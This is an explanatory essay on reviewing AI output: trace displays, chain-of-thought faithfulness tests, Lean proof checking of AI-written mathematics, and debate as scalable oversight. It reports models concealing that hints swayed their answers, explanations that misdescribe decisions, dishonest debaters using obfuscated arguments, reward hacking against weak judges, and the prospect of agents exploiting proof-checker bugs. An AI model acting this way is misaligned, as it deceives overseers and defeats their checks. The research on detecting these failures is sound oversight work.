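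People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because a plan can look sensible even when one of its steps was carried out badly. Checking the official price list is a good plan, for instance, but the flowchart won't show that the agent failed to find the youth price.

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a question mark if the agent could not confirm it, and a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant action and screenshot. New participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one.

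The new interface made little difference to accuracy. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 of 48 before. They were faster when they correctly rejected an answer, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were more confident when they wrongly accepted one, at 4.82 out of 7 instead of 3.64.

The green ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. They were based on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the interface showed a tick. Reviewing only the ticks therefore gave users no independent check on the agent's work. Listing the assumptions seems better, because it turns a missing step into a statement that the user can question, such as "assumes the family does not live in Washington State". Participants liked these lists, although several suspected that some assumptions were missing.

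### Changing the input to test the reasons

None of these displays can expose an explanation that is coherent but false. Finding one requires running the model again with a changed input, as with the sister's museum pass. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a widely used version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

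Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question with no hint.
2. The model answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced the model.
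4. A judge reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

Written hints changed the models' answers 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, far above its 39% in the Anthropic study, probably in part because Young used more explicit hints.

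The rate also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the professor's opinion, it was 53.9% when one judge model classified the responses, and 97.3% when a keyword search was used first and three other judges handled the unclear cases. Presumably the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't give the professor's opinion as the reason for their answer. A reviewer looking for sycophantic agreement needs to distinguish these cases, because a model can mention an opinion and still make up independent reasons for agreeing with it.

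Even an imperfect reasoning trace can be much better evidence of what influenced a model than the explanation it gives to the user. Keyword searches found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its answers. A related analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that in 55.4% of cases only the trace mentioned the hint.

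A tester has to guess what might have influenced the model before testing for it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that each such test has to be designed for a particular task or shortcut. A tester who doesn't think to remove the sister from the request won't find out that mentioning her affected the answer. A model that acknowledges one kind of influence may also not mention another. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

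Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a way to test explanations without planting a hint. Their idea is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its judgment. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. It makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

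gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%.

The gain was between 11% and 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. Models' own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that the models' explanations contained some information about how they made decisions, beyond a plausible story that any good writer could have supplied.

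But 5–15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models making predictions got the related case wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue straight and kill four men, or making it swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Someone who read only the first answer would have thought that the model was consistently applying a familiar moral principle. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way.

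Mayne and colleagues found that the characteristics models explained least faithfully were mostly not sensitive ones such as race and sex. When models predicted people's incomes, for instance, their explanations were most misleading about the effects of education and occupation. The researchers think this is mainly because complicated criteria are hard to put into words.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions more accurately when they could read its explanation of its original answer. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" When AI judges made the predictions instead, explanations written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning did.

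### Showing reasons or showing evidence

The case for showing a model's reasoning is strongest when the reviewer wants to know how the model will behave. A developer deciding whether to use a model for medical assessments can read its explanations, infer its criteria and test that inference on altered cases. A patient or doctor with a single answer needs to know whether that answer is right. It can be right or wrong whether or not the explanation accurately describes how the model reached it.

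People seem to judge an AI's answer better from evidence they can check than from an AI-written explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people looked for errors in AI-generated answers about documents. Some had the full document, some had passages that a keyword search had retrieved from it, and others had an AI-written explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, with comparable quality. The explanations also saved time, but people relied on them too much and were less accurate. Long answers could make this over-reliance worse.

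This fits an earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), which *PaperTrail* (2026) and Palod and colleagues both cite. In that experiment, explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones.

Reviewers may still want both the evidence and an explanation. Participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, considered the underlying evidence most important whether or not they also saw an explanation. But they found explanations useful for spotting where the system might be unreliable, much as the confusing traces were useful in the exam study.

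Evidence helps only if people check it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that users tend to trust answers with references even when the references are irrelevant or fabricated, and that their trust typically falls once they check the references. The invented court decisions in *Mata v. Avianca* had full citations, and the lawyers filed them without confirming that the cases existed.

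Who selects the evidence also matters. In the Magentic-UI studies, some participants accepted wrong answers because the agent had supplied evidence for them, and one said that an agent's citations lead people to check only along the path it took. By contrast, the passages in *To Believe or Not To Believe* came from a search tool, not from the model that wrote the answers. For the student at the museum, a highlighted line giving the standard ticket price as $30 would support the model's mistaken advice, but with a link to the full price list, the student could notice the $20 student ticket.

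Some reasoning can't be checked against an outside source. The reason to believe a new mathematical theorem is its proof, and a reader who misses one bad step may accept a false result. To avoid relying on readers, mathematicians can write the proof in a formal language that a computer can check line by line.

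## What a proof checker settles in AI-written mathematics

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. People write the definitions, statements and proofs in its formal language. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) describes using Lean to verify new research papers. Taylor chose it mainly for Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

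### From a definition to a checked proof

The writer, who may be a person or a model, first defines the terms. Lean's website, for example, defines a prime in one line as a number above 1 that no smaller number above 1 divides. The writer then gives the statement to be proved, such as "every number above 1 has a prime factor", and finally the proof. The writer can spell out each step of the proof or use a program that searches for the steps.

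Lean turns a proof into a long chain of elementary steps. A small program called the *kernel* accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that no proof counts as finished until the kernel has accepted it. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

Most readers in the moral-reasoning experiment overlooked a missing step, but the kernel rejects any proof that has one. It also rejects many correct proofs, because ordinary papers leave out steps that an expert can fill in. Supplying those steps used to take so much work that few mathematicians bothered. Taylor now offers instructions for doing it that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

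### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but the formal statement may differ from the one people have in mind. Goldbach's conjecture, a famously hard problem from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In an invented attempt, someone writes it in Lean like this:

```
def PrimeNumber (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  p > 1 ∧ ∀ d : ℕ, d > 1 → d > p → ¬ d ∣ p

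theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (big : n > 2) (even : 2 ∣ n) :
  ∃ p q : ℕ, PrimeNumber p ∧ PrimeNumber q ∧ p + q = n
```

The second line should rule out any divisor d smaller than p, but the writer has typed `d > p` instead of `d < p`. A larger number never divides a smaller one (zero aside), so under this definition every number above 1 is prime. The "conjecture" is now trivial, because 100 is 2 + 98 and in general n is 2 + (n − 2). The kernel would correctly accept that proof because every step is valid, but the theorem has nothing to do with primes.

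Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example of the opposite mistake. Two lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The statement they actually make is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but its kernel will never accept a proof of it.

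A mistake that makes a statement false shows up when the proof fails. But a statement that is easier to prove than intended can still pass the checker, so once a proof exists, a reviewer should mostly look for ways in which the statement is too weak.

The reviewer has to read more when Mathlib defines fewer of the terms, and the length of the proof makes little difference.

| Theorem | Lean code for the proof | Code to read to check the statement |
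|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | A few lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | None | Over 10,000 lines |

The classification is a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof ran to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents at a time put a proof into Lean over 24 days. Many of the definitions the statement needs, including most of the exceptional "sporadic" groups, are not in Mathlib, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Axiom's versions carefully. According to the post, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence against some errors, such as a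 wrong definition of one sporadic group, because the real group would then presumably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But it doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it lets extra groups in.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper, and the other two relied on a construction that the same error broke. A wrong sign is a detail error, but in a proof it can also invalidate the reasoning, which affects every result that relies on that proof.

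None of the three withdrawn papers had a formal proof. According to Xena, around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but these three had none. Lean's kernel would have rejected any step that depended on the wrong sign. OpenAI had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", in a notice quoted by *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release.

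The number of withdrawn papers is only weak evidence for Lean, because all three withdrawals stem from one error. More than half of the papers had no code, so a random error would probably have occurred in one of those anyway. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the formalised papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, also counted 14 papers that needed repairs within the first few days, which they consider normal for research at this level.

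One of the withdrawn papers was about Weil classes, a special case of the Hodge conjecture. If the conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines just to state, that may be why nobody had formalised the paper. Some of the results that most need a proof checker are probably also the hardest to formalise.

Even the papers with code left readers with work to do. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena estimates that around 38 had code that does not even state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena considers that an impressive achievement, but it is not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and it promised in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add formalisations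 as it obtained them. Still, *OpenAI Math Collection* puts a "Lean" badge on every group of papers that has a formalisation, and a hurried reader could easily take the badge to cover the headline result. (The green ticks in the web-browsing experiment may have misled people in a similar way.)

A reader also has to know that somebody ran the check. When Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to look at the 13 million lines of code. The author isolated the code from the rest of the computer, since AI-written code could in theory delete files, but the computer ran out of memory. The author would not make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people who read that a proof "is checked in Lean" will have to trust someone else's report of the check.

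Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena found that people had still not done the necessary tests on many of the papers, though the author had no reason to expect any to fail. A referee has to follow every step of an ordinary paper, but can go straight to the statement and the references if the paper has a complete and matching Lean proof. A journal could use this as an escalation rule and reserve its most patient readers for papers without formal proofs.

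OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the results, which may or may not accurately describe how it found them. If a proof checker verified the proofs, the theorems could be trusted either way, because the proofs contain all the reasons anyone needs to believe them.

### What the experts added on Yang–Mills theory

The clearest example of dividing work between a proof checker and human experts comes from physics. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4 gravitons, 2026) recounts how Yang and Mills wrote down a new type of theory in 1954, whose quantum version physicists now use to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that this quantum theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The company gave the proof to five experts, who had not expected it or asked for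 it.

In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question for them was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In a statement three weeks earlier, Douglas and colleagues had said they were working on this by comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one.

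OpenAI had picked out one formal theorem that was supposed to confirm its announcement. The experts found this theorem "initially a bit too weak", because it did not fully show that the proof was about Yang–Mills theory. This is a much milder version of the Goldbach mistake. The proof was valid, but some other theory could presumably have met the same conditions. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. So the result stands, but the kernel's check of the original theorem could not have shown that.

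The experts also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. Lean records which theorems a proof uses, but not who had the ideas. Missing credit is a confident omission, and as with a missing court decision, a reviewer has to know the literature already to find it. Mathematicians had been worried about attribution for months. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, warned that AI companies were threatening the integrity of proof and attribution, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. OpenAI says it will improve the citations in future releases.

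The kernel also doesn't assess importance, since it accepts a trivial identity and a historic theorem in the same way. Someone has to explain, for instance, that the Yang–Mills result is half of a famous prize problem. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the other half, a proof of the "mass gap", was still open in late November. AI can also produce rankings of importance. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October papers include apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models drew up that list.

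This work takes experts time, and other people had to wait while the committee kept the proof private. The title of Lausson (2026), *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, refers to weeks of frustration among mathematicians. On 9 November the committee announced it was putting the proof online. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, because a proof can then appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they also think the physics community should decide on such a policy, not the group applying it. In the meantime they have released the rest of OpenAI's material, with every item marked as unassessed and the problems they already know of attached. They have also received several submissions from others and cannot promise to review each one, since computers can check many more proofs than these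 five people can interpret.

### Checking the checker

The kernel is itself a program, and a bug in it could let a false proof through. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), links to two reports from August alone. Some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen any agent try this unless asked to.

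The main defence is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people. A false proof would then have to pass all of them, which is unlikely unless they share a flaw. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command checks a proof with all of them.

One of the four, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind it is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself, but the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain a bug. So Breitner had AI translate the kernel into a second programming language, Rust, and used another tool to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. The same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' software. Breitner could choose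 the second checker to cover a known weakness of the first, whereas a team using AI code reviewers often has to guess whether a second model will miss different errors from the first.

An AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, appeared in November 2026. Mathematicians rushed to check it and ran it through con-leche.

### Proofs about software

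The proof for con-leche is an example of *formal verification*, which means proving that a program has a stated property. Unlike an ordinary test, a proof can cover every input the statement allows.

For decades, formal verification was too expensive for most software. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel (the system's core, unrelated to Lean's kernel). Its engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program, and wrote more than 20 times as many lines of proof as of code. Langley expects language models to change this, because once the statement is correct, it hardly matters what the proof looks like. The two exceptions he mentions are that people have to repair proofs when the code changes, and that a complicated proof can use up a computer's memory.

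In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced a large project of this kind in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Attempting a proof can be a good way to find bugs, because a false property has no valid proof. Langley describes working for hours on a proof before realising that the goal was false, which is frustrating for the person writing the proof but very useful to anyone who relies on the program.

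The proofs hold, but only for what their statements cover. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Single-threaded programs do one thing at a time, so the result does not cover faults that appear only when several parts run at once. It also covers only the test programs, and another program could use the library in ways that they do not. The library could also return a wrong answer without causing a memory error.

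The size limit on the inputs a proof covers can matter too. In an invented example, a program counts the bytes of a file with a counter that returns to zero after 65,535. Given a 70,000-byte file, the program would reserve far too little memory and write past the end of it. A proof that covers only inputs of up to 4,096 bytes can be valid even though the program has this bug. A customer who reads only "formally verified" will not know to ask about the limit.

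People therefore have to read these statements as carefully as the Yang–Mills committee read OpenAI's. This may be manageable for basic security, because "no memory errors" means much the same thing from one library to the next, and an expert who has stated it once can reuse most of that work. But someone who knows the aviation rules has to write the statement of what a program that calculates an aircraft's reserve fuel should do, and if they swap the figures for jets and piston engines, Lean will accept a proof that the program follows the wrong rule.

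## Debate between models before a human judge

A proof checker can only settle claims written in a formal language, and most questions people ask models have no such form. Debate is a scalable oversight method for these questions. Two models defend opposing answers, and a person who could not settle the question unaided decides which model wins.

### Why a lie might lose

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models. The simplest version works like this:

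1. Both models see a question.
2. Each model states its answer.
3. The models take turns making short statements. Each tries to defend its own answer and attack the weakest claim in the other's case.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.

The debate is zero-sum, so each model has an incentive to expose the other's errors. After training, a model could answer questions without debating, because it would have learned to give answers that would hold up under debate.

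Irving and colleagues give the example of someone who asks where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. The person prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look better. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which makes Bali look better again. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen wrongly, so the exchange should continue until neither model can change the judge's mind.

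The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A counting problem shows why this might be true. Suppose Alice says there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. Bob makes her split the total, and she says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 above. The first figure is right, so Bob makes her split the second. Each time she splits a false figure, at least one of the two new figures must also be false, and Bob challenges it. After seven splits, Alice is left claiming that a single number, such as 99, is prime. The judge divides 99 by 3 and Bob wins, without the judge having to count the primes.

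Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick calculations could use debate to settle extremely hard problems, including who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns. They treat this result as an analogy, because human judges are not reliable calculators. Experiments are needed to find out whether lies are harder to defend in front of people.

### Stories the judge could not read

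*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that, in earlier experiments, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help judges answer difficult reading questions.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a much better result with longer debates between models. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement called *consultancy*.

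Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with the single adviser and 60% with no help. They also had a fair idea of when they were right. Khan and colleagues found that judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. This confidence threshold could serve as an escalation rule, with the remaining questions going to someone who can read the story.

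The verified quotations were essential because, as Khan and colleagues point out, without them the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was correct. The judges also lacked only information, whereas a person who oversees a very capable model may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with weaker models in place of human judges. Debate beat the single adviser across the tasks. It also beat the judge's unaided answers when the judge could not see the source article, except with the weakest judge. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, as in mathematics and logic, debate did little or no better than the judge answering alone. Some of the improvement in Khan's experiment probably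 came from the judges receiving the right quotations, with the arguments adding less.

Kenton and colleagues also studied cases in which the stronger model chose which answer to defend. When that model argued alone, it convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, the judge was much better at noticing wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Debate is therefore preferable where wrong answers do more harm than delays.

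### Human judges since 2025

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half already held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. GPT-4o played either the debaters or a single adviser, and had reference sources to cite. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

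Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges about ten little-known subjects, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of judges with a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

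This improvement is real but less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would score 50%. The percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Combining several judges' verdicts helped more, with a majority vote reaching 62.5% and a vote weighted by confidence reaching 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other afterwards added nothing.

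Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for ways to mislead the judge. Two models debated who had committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a strong first impression. Among 369 judges, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. (The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.)

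Judges in this experiment were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the gap may partly reflect two easy stories and two hard ones rather than an effect of speaking order.

| Questions | Evidence in the debate | Single adviser: accuracy before and after | Debate: accuracy before and after |
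|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden science-fiction stories | Quotations that a program had matched to the text | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| COVID-19 claims | Cited sources | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Little-known science and technology | The models' arguments | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Detective stories | The models' accounts of the story | Not tested | About 50% afterwards |

(For the hidden stories, the "before" figure comes from judges who answered with no help.)

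As of late 2026, people have done better with a debate than with a single adviser every time researchers compared the two. But accuracy after a debate ranges from little better than guessing to 88%. It was highest where the judge received evidence that had passed an independent check, though the tasks differ in many other ways that may also have contributed.

The evidence on whether lies are harder to defend is also mixed. In Khan's debates, more persuasive models had a larger advantage when they argued for the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied conversations with a single persuader and found that arguing for the truth helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones. When people had little confidence in their own answer, models were as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths. Lying may be harder in a debate because an opponent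 can quote the source.

### Errors an opponent can expose

Debate is well suited to catching errors of detail that contradict a record, such as a wrong dose in a hospital summary, because the opposing model can quote the record.

An opponent can also point out an omission, as Alice did with the passport, which gives the judge something specific to check. But the opponent has to notice the omission first, so debate moves the search from the human judge to a model without making it easier. AI judges of clinical notes were poor at noticing omissions unless they first listed the facts.

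Debate seems especially useful against sycophantic agreement, because one side always argues against what the judge believes. In Rahman's experiment, judges who started with a mistaken view ended up with the right answer only 19% of the time when a single adviser argued for that view, compared with 75% when the adviser argued for the truth. The researchers had assigned the adviser its position, so this was not true sycophancy, but a model that flatters its user would presumably have a similar effect. A lone adviser that always disagreed would not solve the problem, because judges who began with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when the adviser argued against them.

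Debate protects against a judge's mistaken belief only if one of the models argues against it. In the original protocol, the models choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so both could give the answer they expect the judge to like. Assigning them opposite sides makes them disagree, but one of them will defend the right answer only if that answer is among the options.

In all four experiments with human judges, the researchers knew the truth and assigned one debater to defend it. Outside the laboratory, two copies of a model may share a mistaken belief, as the AI code reviewers did about which codes a patient's main diagnosis could use. The copies could then debate some other part of the program and never mention the error.

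*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to this situation. One model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of the five combinations of models, cutting the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those two also did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and treated its opinion as testimony. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that debate wouldn't help when the critic lacks the knowledge the judge needs.

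Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in that experiment. For problems like these, a single critic such as CriticGPT may be as useful as a full debate while using fewer resources.

When a model fabricates its reasoning, the opposing model can point out an invalid step or an invented laboratory result, but it usually can't show that a plausible explanation differs from how the model actually reached its answer.

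### A flaw that neither side can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob wins because he always knows which of Alice's two figures is false. Around 2020, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and reported in *Debate update* that an honest debater often doesn't know which of the opponent's claims is false.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has smaller prime factors, but nobody knew what they were. A dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and so has none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Splitting the claims further only adds more claims that could contain the error.

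The dishonest debater can also insist that the honest side's proof contains an error somewhere. The judge sees two long arguments, and nearly every step that anyone examines turns out to be correct. Barnes and Christiano call the dishonest version an *obfuscated argument*. They don't expect this example to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

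The dishonest debater supports a false answer with a claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true, then supports that claim in the same way. After many rounds, the argument contains several false claims, and not even the debater knows which they are. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a long argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn it.

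Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing who has to find the error:

1. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks a claim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until a person can judge what remains.

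For RSA-2048, Bob could give each of the two claims a probability of about 50%, which is too low to support Alice's conclusion. Alice also doesn't know where the factors are, so she can't reliably show that either estimate is wrong, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

Because of this protection, an honest Alice is sure of winning only if she has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities. Suppose her argument needs all of 100 independent steps to be true. If Bob gives each step a 99% probability, the chance that they all hold is only 37%, and a human judge can hardly tell 99% from 100%. Alice may then lose even though she is right. The protocol allows such false alarms because it can't distinguish a correct but fragile argument from an obfuscated one. Many long mathematical proofs are fragile in this way, so a proof checker suits them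 better.

The guarantee has other conditions. The problem must break down into parts that an honest prover can solve, and the proof treats the human's verdict on the last small claim as correct. Bob's success against a dishonest prover is also an average over many questions, and he may need somewhat more computation than Alice. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected.)

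*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a conclusion, and says that 66 of them do. If most don't, at least 17 of those 66 must be false examples. Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one at random, so ten checks would catch her about 95% of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, one false example could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let him win by objecting that her argument is too fragile.

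Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy on every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts. But the theory treats those verdicts as the truth, and Liu's detective experiment shows how easily a judge's verdict can shift.

### One method for every error

If debate could expose any error, there would be little reason to match reviewers and checks to kinds of error. A hospital could use debate for everything without having to guess whether a summary contains a wrong dose or lacks an important finding, because the opposing model would look for whatever was wrong and show it to the judge. This possibility is probably the best argument against matching, and the theory of debate gives it some support.

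Training experiments give debate some further support. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge that rewarded it. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, and with a critic it stayed near its peak as training went on.

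But the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which sometimes kept the critic from explaining itself properly. So even a general method needs rules that fit the particular judge's weaknesses. Carro's experiment also suggests that the effect of debate depends on the judge. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be chance.

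The experiments mostly scored verdicts as right or wrong, so they don't show whether debate catches omissions as well as it catches false claims. A study that planted both kinds of error would be a much better test.

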